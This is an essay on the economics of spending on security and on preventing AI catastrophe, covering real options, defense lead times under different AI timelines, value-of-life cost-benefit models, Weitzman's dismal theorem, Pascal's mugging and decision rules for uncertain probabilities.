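Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in 2003, and *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) restates their example. A company can hire security consultants for a flat, non-refundable $1 million, which covers the year or what remains of it. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. If it hires them at once, it comes out $440,000 ahead on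 average. If it waits a month, it hires them only if the higher figure is right, and comes out $600,000 ahead on average. The option to wait is worth the difference, $160,000.

That figure is the average gain from waiting minus the average cost. Half the time, waiting saves the company from a contract that would have lost it $520,000, an average gain of $260,000. The other half, the company loses $200,000 that the consultants would have saved it in the first month, an average cost of $100,000. If AI pushed those first-month losses above $520,000, the company should hire the consultants immediately, even though it would learn just as much by waiting.

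The case for waiting to spend on security depends on being able to learn from attacks without losing much money, but a breach can be expensive. The retailer Target had already planned to spend about $100 million on chip-card technology when it discovered a major breach in December 2013, but it sped up the project only afterwards.

A good forecast can replace the month of waiting. In a second version of the example, the company joins a group of firms that share details of their breaches, and this gives it a signal that predicts its own likely losses correctly 85 percent of the time. If it hires at once when the signal indicates high losses and waits otherwise, it comes out $646,000 ahead, which is better than always waiting. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues calculate that the signal should change the company's decision only if it is right more than 72 percent of the time. Forecasts of AI attacks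 would have to meet a similar threshold, though it would be lower for a company that stands to lose more while it waits.

The consultants' client is unsure how much it will lose. A defender may also be unsure which attack will come, and Böhme and Moore (2010) study this problem in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. In their model, a defender protects a $1 million asset against 25 kinds of attack. The defender knows what each defense costs but knows only roughly how hard each attack is. The attacker knows exactly how hard each one is, uses the cheapest attack still open in each round, and stops when none is profitable. The table compares a defender who must buy everything at the start with one who can add defenses after seeing attacks.

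| Uncertainty about the attacks | Defenses bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defenses later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks than one who has only one chance to invest, but it earns a return of 53 percent on its security spending instead of 31 percent, because it can use each attack to decide what to defend next. At high uncertainty, the defender with only one chance gives up. British banks had a similar experience with payment cards. After PINs cut fraud in shops, criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without a card present faster than the banks had expected,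 and many banks then began to issue PIN readers for online payments.

The result is less comforting for AI threats. In the model, each successful attack costs $25,000, a small fraction of the asset's value, and the defender can close the gap in later rounds. A defender who needs three years to close it would suffer the same attack many times. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and say that public policy may still have to make up for the harm to others. When they add large up-front costs to the model, a moderately uncertain defender buys more protection at the start, although irreversible costs usually favor delay in real-options theory. A board therefore cannot assume that it should postpone an expensive defense.

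Boards can also run a small trial before committing to a full program. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) concerns companies that adopt AI, but much of its reasoning carries over to security. A company that only waits keeps its flexibility but gains no ability of its own, while one that runs a small trial learns things about its operations that it could not learn from outside. The water company could replace the controllers at one pumping station, find out how long the job really takes, and perhaps shorten the full program. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that delaying a decision counts as a real option only if the possible loss is limited. Waiting does not meet that condition when the threat could bankrupt the company.

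*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines how long an AI developer should wait before pausing new development to put its computing power into safety research. In the paper's main comparison, the pause lasts twelve months, during which safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Pausing later makes the research more productive, because the models are stronger, and gives the results less time to go out of date. But the developer runs a risk every month until its knowledge improves, and no pause can undo risks it has already taken. The best date depends on whether the future risk removed exceeds the risk run while learning.

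### A defense that takes three years

For a slow defense, much of the cost of delay appears years later. The following illustration uses invented numbers and a constant hazard rate, so that the threat is as likely to arrive next month as in any later month, provided it has not yet arrived. A defense takes three years to build. The board can start now and be ready in year 3, or start in two years and be ready in year 5. If the median arrival is *m* years away, then:

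P(arrival before year *t*) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The choice of schedule affects readiness only if the threat arrives between year 3 and year 5. If it arrives earlier, the defense is late on either schedule, and if it arrives later, the defense is ready on either. The last column of the table shows the same gain for a defense that takes six months. The gains come from unrounded figures.

| Median arrival | Threat comes first, start now | Threat comes first, start in two years | Gain from starting now | Gain for a six-month defense |
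|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.8% | 29.3% | 10.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 4 years | 40.5% | 58.0% | 17.4 points | 26.9 points |
| 2 years | 64.6% | 82.3% | 17.7 points | 42.0 points |
| 1 year | 87.5% | 96.9% | 9.4 points | 53.0 points |

As timelines shorten, the gain from starting early on the slow defense rises to a peak of about 18.6 points, when the median timeline is 2.7 years. It then falls because the threat will probably arrive before the defense is ready, even with an early start. The gain for the fast defense is still rising at a median of one year. The two gains are nearly equal at ten years, but at one year the gain for the fast defense is more than five times as large. If the two defenses cost the same and protect equally well, spending should shift from the slow one to the fast one as timelines shorten. Defenses rarely match in both cost and protection, though, and some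 slow defenses have no fast substitute.

If the company loses £50 million when the threat comes first, starting now instead of in two years is worth £8.7 million, because it lowers the chance of that loss by 17.4 percentage points. Delaying a £10 million program by two years would earn about £0.8 million in interest at 4 percent. With a four-year median, the board should therefore wait only if it expects to learn something worth about £8 million. A trial that cut the remaining build time from three years to two would help a little, lowering the chance that the threat comes first after a two-year wait from 58 percent to 50 percent.

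The slow defense's value falls at short timelines if the loss happens only once, when the threat arrives. Theft of model weights is close to this, because a thief needs to succeed only once, but ransomware gangs come back. For repeated losses, a better measure is how long the company goes unprotected after the threat arrives. Starting now instead of in two years shortens that period by an average of 0.5 years if the threat's median arrival date is ten years away, 1.0 at four years, 1.5 at two and 1.9 at one. Against a recurring threat, an early start therefore becomes more valuable as timelines shorten, even when the defense will almost certainly be ready only after the threat arrives.

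The effect of a delay also depends on the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the threat will arrive between year 4 and year 6, with every date in that range equally likely. A board that starts now is certain to be ready, and waiting two years raises its chance of being late from zero to 50%. Under a constant hazard rate with the same five-year median, the same delay would raise that chance by only 16 percentage points. But a one-year delay would not raise it at all under the narrow forecast. A forecaster who can rule out early dates gives the board a period in which it can safely wait, but few AI forecasters can honestly rule them out.

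### Whether short timelines deserve the money

Unlike the board in that example, which had one defense to schedule, people who fund AI safety work have to divide their money among scenarios. Some argue that funders should concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger of *AI takeover* (AI systems seizing control from humans) is higher. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this. It separates the probability of a scenario from *leverage*, the expected effect of a given strategy if that scenario happens, and a funder should multiply the two.

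The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines the leverage of work against AI takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if humans stay in control. Two contributors separately estimated that this value is 30 to 50 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because sudden progress in the 2027 scenario would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power. They also put it 55 to 90 percent higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. On these numbers, a project has to cut takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario. If the funder thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the project has to cut risk by about 2.6 to 3 points.

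Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet the first of these conditions, and should work on short timelines. Funders probably don't meet it, because new projects could not usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Funders' resources can also grow over a longer period. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Nine years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. Governments and other donors would probably spend more over the same period, so any one funder would have less to add.

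The estimates are weak support for any of this. The two contributors' values for the 2035 future differ by a factor of four (0.27 against 0.068), and they admit that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. The distinction between people and money is better supported, and it is consistent with the lead-time table. A grant is usually a slow defense because the recipient still has to hire staff and build something, while a researcher who already knows the problem is a fast one. In the 2027 scenario, a grant made in December 2026 would have barely a year to have any effect.

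Slow work may lose less value under short AI timelines than its schedule suggests. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research program can direct AI systems that later take over the research. This seems right for ideas, designs and perhaps software, where AI could cut the remaining build time. It does not help much with physical upgrades, such as a half-finished replacement of pump controllers.

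Short timelines also deserve weight in planning even when they are not the most likely. A defense finished early still works if the threat comes late, though the funder gives up some interest and the defense wears somewhat in the meantime. A program due in 2035 offers little protection in 2028. Forethought partly agrees, because researchers who prepare for an early date can move on to other problems if it passes. But it adds that some long-term work suffers if delayed. For example, a funder who wants a strong AI safety community in China by 2040 may need to start now. This suggests that a security budget should cover fast protections first, along with an early, possibly small, start on slow ones that have no substitute.

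### From the frontier to the attackers

All these calculations depend on the date when attackers get the capability, but most forecasts give the date when it first exists. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models the time between the two. Each potential attacker compares the capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that the capability is possible, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge reduce the cost, and more attackers find it worth having. Export controls and rules on cloud computing raise the cost again, but mainly affect attackers who could almost afford it. These controls can weaken over time even if governments never relax them. Sytsma concludes that they delay attackers for a limited time, and that governments should use that time to build defenses around the other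 things an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models are widespread.

Researchers have measured this delay for attackers who rely on published model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap is smaller in cyber skills. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier measurements. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a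 wide margin* describes an American government analysis in which Chinese models have gained cyber skills since early 2025 but have consistently trailed American ones.

A delay of a few months before attackers get the capability noticeably changes the risk for the three-year defense. If the capability's median arrival is four years away and the defense is started now, the chance that attackers have the capability before the defense is ready is 41 percent with no delay, 37 percent with a four-month delay, and 31 percent with a ten-month delay. A board that budgeted on the old gap of ten months, rather than four, would underestimate the risk by about six percentage points, even if its forecast of the frontier was exactly right.

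Some defenders can't count on any delay. A developer that keeps its strongest model private may still face a state that already has the skill to steal it. A government worried about a dangerous failure inside a developer's own computers has only until the model runs there to prepare, because such a failure doesn't require an outsider to acquire the model.

Delaying a model's release can also hurt defenders, who may need the model to find and repair their own vulnerabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that attackers and defenders each get a substitute for a withheld model at their own constant rate. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years, so withholding the model gives these attackers a head start. Commey stresses that this does not settle whether to publish the model, because publication also helps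 unskilled criminals and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

A developer could instead give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. The head start works only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. If attackers find one at Commey's baseline rate and the public release comes after one year, defenders who need six months on average to deploy would finish first 64 percent of the time, and those who need three years would finish first 19 percent of the time. Even if the developer never published the model, the slower group would finish first only 26 percent of the time.

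## Small probabilities of very large losses

The defenders in the examples so far could put a price on what they might lose, such as £50 million. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe has to weigh money against a small chance that many or all of its citizens die. Economists' standard method for doing this gives a very large sum even when the chance is only 1 percent. Whether the government should spend that much depends on how well the spending works and how reliable an estimate of such a small probability can be.

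### What a 1 percent risk is worth

American agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million. They get this *value of a statistical life* from how people treat small risks, for example from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year of GDP per person.

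Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds an economic model on this figure. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, was struck by the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, after about ten years. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar would bring as much satisfaction if consumed as it brings through a better chance of survival. That condition can be rearranged as:

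spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

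The full model adds diminishing returns. Its baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent without any spending, that no amount of spending can remove half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. It gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes.

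| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. Average best spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best, approximately, when:

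share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years until the danger × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, because the product would be 0.3.

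### A problem with the percentages

The baseline result fails a cost-benefit check in dollars. With GDP of $85,000 per person, 15.8 percent is about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. This spending lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the program costs about four times its benefit.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years of consumption, so it compares one year's cost with ten years' protection. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones correctly spreads the $100,000 over ten to twenty years. If all ten years of spending count as a cost, the lower bound falls from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year, and optimal spending at the baseline falls to zero. With the other baseline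 values unchanged, the risk has to exceed about 2.4 percent before any spending is worthwhile. At 5 percent, the lower of the two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, optimal spending is about 8 percent of GDP.

The corrected model therefore gives a much less settled answer than the published one. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones still recommended spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That could be right, but a 1 percent risk is not enough to justify it unless spending works better than the baseline assumes. The effectiveness of spending is also the input with the least evidence. Agencies have studied the value of life for decades, and forecasters publish estimates of the risk, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending reduces extinction risk.

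### A case built on cheaper measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a second argument for large spending, starting from a list of things a government could buy. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and combine published risk estimates for the next century of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

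Their package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
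- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without giving any weight to future generations. It would break even by lowering the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs even with the other cautious assumptions.

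They reach a firmer conclusion than the corrected version of Jones's model mainly because they expect each dollar to reduce risk by far more. In Jones's baseline, reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $10 trillion, 25 times the price of the package they expect to achieve the same reduction. Their estimate is plausible, but it rests on their judgment in a thought experiment. They imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

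The pandemic measures have better support because their benefits can be estimated from a disaster that has already happened. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. There is no comparable past disaster from which to estimate the benefits of AI safety and governance, which make up at most $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

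Future generations are deliberately left out of both arguments. *Longtermists*, who give high priority to humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mostly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as paying for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization, and voters would not accept the taxes. Shulman and Thornley expect policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would.

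### The dismal theorem

Jones considers a catastrophe of only one size, but real catastrophes vary widely in severity. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst and least likely outcomes can outweigh all the others, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. He focused mainly on climate change but listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes.

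The argument begins with the ordinary idea that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. Economists often describe this with a formula in which the value of an extra dollar is:

1 ÷ consumption^(risk aversion)

With a risk aversion of 2, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people after they lose half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much after they lose 99 percent.

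Suppose an analyst knows that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal bell curve of known width. Ruinous losses are so rare under this curve that they add little to the average value of an extra dollar in the future. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width might be larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a Student-t distribution, which has *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off much more slowly than under the bell curve.

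As losses get deeper, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of the loss falls, so the average value of that dollar is infinite. Society should therefore be willing to give up almost anything today for a little more consumption in the future. More data makes the tail thinner but cannot remove the problem, because extreme events rarely appear in the data.

Weitzman did not think governments should spend everything they have. He made the answer finite by assuming a lowest level of consumption, below which people die, and tied that level to the value of life. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest share of consumption that society would give up to remove a chance *q* of such a disaster works out as:

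share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

λ is the value of what would be lost, in multiples of yearly consumption. For an individual life it is roughly 100. For a whole civilization, Weitzman tried 1,000, which means a 0.5 percent chance of disaster justifies giving up 83 percent of consumption. If λ is 100, the same chance justifies giving up 33 percent. The result is no longer infinite, but it now depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

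### Putting a limit on the loss

William Nordhaus, a Yale climate economist, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) describes an asteroid that might destroy the Earth and could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original formula for the value of a dollar, we should pay that much even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 billion, or far smaller. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. Societies accept a tiny chance of total ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive, so the loss must be finite.

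The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough. In a simplified version, Nordhaus assumes that the probability of deep losses follows a power law with exponent *k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The average value of an extra dollar is then infinite only if risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4 for falls of more than roughly 15 percent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Even with *k* at 2.4, the average value would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 3.4, well above Weitzman's value of 2.

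This evidence applies poorly to a global catastrophe, because each of those countries collapsed while other countries could still trade with it and send aid. The most extreme data points also all come from one country, Liberia. Weitzman argued that past experience cannot show how bad the worst outcomes might be, and adding more national disasters to the data does not solve that problem.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, makes a simpler reply in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010). He accepts that the tails may well be fat but denies that an extra dollar can ever be infinitely valuable. If that value has a limit, a thin-tailed forecast can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He compares two forecasts of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed forecast gives a 1.7 percent chance of 20°C or more, and the thin-tailed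 one gives 0.0045 percent. The table shows the average value of an extra dollar under each forecast, calculated from his formulas with a risk aversion of 2. A dollar is worth 1 if there is no warming.

| Value of a dollar stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | no limit | 13.0 | infinite |

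The thin-tailed forecast gives the higher value at the 5°C limit because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. So Pindyck is right that fat tails alone do not determine how much to spend. But the last column also supports Weitzman, who warned that any limit would give a finite answer that depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. Under the fat-tailed forecast, moving the limit from 5°C to 20°C multiplies the value by more than two and a half, even though consumption has already fallen by 83 percent at the lower limit.

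Catastrophes still matter under both replies. Pindyck says that if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and we can reduce it, we should act, with or without a theory of tails. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention. For a government thinking about AI, the theorem is probably useful mainly as a warning about averages. A budget based on the most likely level of damage can be much too low, and a few simulations with modest losses won't reveal the problem.

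### Several catastrophes at once

A government that accepts this reasoning for AI has to accept it for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change too. In Pindyck's example, each of twelve possible catastrophes would justify spending 10 percent of GDP if it were the only one, so spending that much on all twelve would take 120 percent of GDP.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) analyzes how much society would give up to avert catastrophes when it faces more than one. In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. If society faced only one, it would give up 33 percent of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. When it faces both, it would give up 40 percent to avert just one, because people who have already lost half their consumption suffer more from losing half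 of the rest. It would give up 60 percent to avert both, which is less than twice the 40 percent it would give up to avert one, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful.

Suppose that averting each of the two catastrophes costs 35 percent of consumption. Averting either one alone is worth 40 percent, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society does best by averting only one, because once it has paid for the first, averting the second is worth only 33 percent of what is left, which is less than the cost.

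To find the best combination in general, Martin and Pindyck convert each catastrophe's benefit and cost from shares of consumption into utility:

B = (1 − share society would pay)^(1 − risk aversion) − 1

K = (1 − share it would have to pay)^(1 − risk aversion) − 1

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. If society is already going to avert the first catastrophe, it should avert the second as well only if:

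B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

With a risk aversion of 2, if society would give up 5 percent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe, averting a second is worthwhile only if the benefit is at least about 1.05 times the cost. If society would give up half its consumption to avert the first, the benefit of averting the second must be at least twice the cost. Many small threats can have the same effect as a few large ones. If there are dozens of threats, and averting each is worth 2 percent of consumption but costs 1.5 percent, society should avert only 17 of them if risk aversion is 2, and only 6 if it is 4.

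This matters a lot for budgets as large as the ones Jones published, because three programs at 15.8 percent of GDP each would take 47 percent of GDP. It makes little difference to Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about 0.13 percent of GDP a year and already covers three kinds of catastrophe.

The result also concerns threats that reduce consumption, where a second threat makes averting the first more valuable. When the threats are to people's lives, a second one can make averting the first less valuable, because some of the people saved from an AI catastrophe would die in a pandemic anyway. Jones notes that the model could allow for this by giving the future less weight, and expects little change as long as the other risks are small.

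### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger says he will use secret powers to kill a million people unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If you think the chance is too small to justify paying, he can raise the number of victims until paying seems worthwhile. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of spending to guard against AI catastrophes sometimes say that it relies on the same trick of multiplying a vast loss by a made-up probability.

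One possible defense is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. This blocks the mugger's argument, but the result depends on how one divides up the risks. If a hundred independent threats each have a 0.01 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 1 percent. A government that ignored everything below 0.1 percent would ignore all hundred, but it would prepare if an adviser described them as a single threat. Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary and rejects the idea that analysts should set a probability to zero because it is small and imprecise, since the imprecision is what makes the tail fat.

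A better defense is to limit the loss, as Nordhaus and Pindyck do. The table applies the standard value of $10 million per life to 330 million Americans and shows the largest one-time payment that would be worth making to eliminate the risk.

| Chance that everyone dies | Value per person | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $33 trillion |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $330 billion |
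| 1 in a million | $10 | $3.3 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | a tenth of a cent | $330,000 |

The objection is weak when the probability is 1 percent. Nordhaus mentions building codes designed for the "100-year earthquake", which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, and nobody considers those codes a case of Pascal's mugging. The $33 trillion in the table is too high, because it exceeds a year's GDP and people value each remaining dollar more as they give up more of them, but even a much smaller sum would be large. Someone who rejects the spending has to argue that the true probability is far below 1 percent or that the spending won't work.

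A probability of 0.01 percent is not too small to count either, since economists often derive the value of a statistical life from changes in risk of about that size. But safety regulators can count tens of thousands of road deaths a year, whereas nobody could tell from any record whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01 percent or 0.001 percent. Using the lower figure cuts the value of eliminating the risk for the United States from $330 billion to $33 billion. The objection is therefore strong as a complaint about weak evidence, but it supports decision rules that don't rely on a single probability more than it supports ignoring the threat.

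For much smaller probabilities, it is mainly the limit on the loss that keeps the justified spending low. If the chance of Nordhaus's asteroid were 1 in 10 billion, the United States should pay at most $330,000 to deflect it, not $10 trillion. Pascal's mugging becomes a problem again if the loss has no limit, or an enormous one. If the catastrophe would also prevent a million times as many future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, the $330,000 becomes $330 billion. Arguments that depend on future generations are therefore much more vulnerable to this objection than the two cost-benefit cases, which leave future generations out.

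However, the evidence for a threat can be weak for different reasons. Weitzman compares three threats. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that a very large asteroid will almost certainly not hit the Earth in the next two centuries. There is less data on genetically modified crops, but there is a good reason for optimism, since countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few of them took over. For extreme warming, he found neither reassuring data nor a reassuring theory. Advanced AI seems closest to extreme warming. The mugger's threat differs from all of these because the only evidence for it is the word of someone who profits if you believe him.

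### When the spending may not work

Someone can accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still refuse to spend money on reducing it because they think nobody knows how. This objection is easy to confuse with doubt about the probability, partly because both lead to the same budget. Spending is zero in about a third of Jones's simulations, which Gilson explains as cases where the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem does not include any policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect the budget, however terrible they are.

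Better forecasts can help a government that doubts the 5 percent figure, but they can't show whether a safety program works. A government that doubts the program needs trials, such as paying skilled attackers to try to steal model weights from a protected system. These trials can measure part of the program's effect, but they can't show how much a better-protected system lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

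Doubt about effectiveness also makes the argument depend on tiny probabilities again. The AI share of Shulman and Thornley's package has to lower the risk by only 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself, but nobody can tell a program that achieves this from one that has no effect or slightly raises the risk, for example by helping developers build powerful systems sooner.

A program can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a $10 billion program has a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and otherwise does nothing. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it is worth $65 billion on average, well above its cost. If it also has a 10 percent chance of raising the risk by the same amount, it is worth nothing on average, even to someone who is certain that the danger is real.

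## Choosing without a trusted probability

Suppose a company can buy a defense against a new kind of attack for £10 million. An early attack would cost the company £100 million without the defense and £20 million with it. If *p* is the chance of an early attack, the expected cost in millions of pounds is 100*p* for waiting and 10 + 20*p* for investing. Investing is cheaper on average when *p* is above 12.5 percent.

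A company that trusted its estimate of *p* could stop there. But one forecaster may put *p* at 5 percent and another at 10 or 40 percent, and the company may have no good reason to believe one over the other. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which do not all lead this company to the same choice.

### Averaging the forecasts

The company could use a weighted average of the forecasts. With equal weights, forecasts of 5 and 10 percent average 7.5 percent, so the company should wait. Forecasts of 5 and 40 percent average 22.5 percent, so it should invest. In the second case, investing is cheaper as long as the 40 percent forecast gets a weight of at least 21 percent, so the weights don't have to be exact.

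The main objection to a weighted average is that the weights are probabilities too, and the company may have no better evidence for them than for *p*. An average also hides disagreement. If two forecasters both say 22.5 percent, the company gains nothing by finding out which is better. If they say 5 and 40 percent and each is equally likely to be right, finding out which is right before deciding would save the company £3 million on average, because it could wait if the answer is 5 percent and invest if it is 40 percent.

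### Planning for the worst forecast

People often treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins, and experimenters have since studied this preference in detail. No single probability can explain it, because black and red would each have to be less than 50 percent likely in the second urn.

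Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose instead that a person has a whole set of probabilities in mind and judges each choice by its worst expected result across the set. This is *maxmin expected utility*:

value of a choice = lowest expected utility under any probability in the set

They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if following this rule. One condition, *uncertainty aversion*, is that a person who likes two bets equally likes a random mix of them at least as much. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings thinks the second urn is between 30 and 70 percent black. Under the rule, a bet that pays $100 if they guess the color correctly is worth $30 to them, whichever color they choose. Tossing a coin to choose the color gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so that bet is worth $50.

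Both choices cost the company more as *p* rises, so only the highest forecast matters. If *p* lies between 5 and 10 percent, the worst expected cost is £10 million for waiting and £12 million for investing, so the company waits. If the range extends to 40 percent, those costs rise to £40 million and £18 million, and the company invests.

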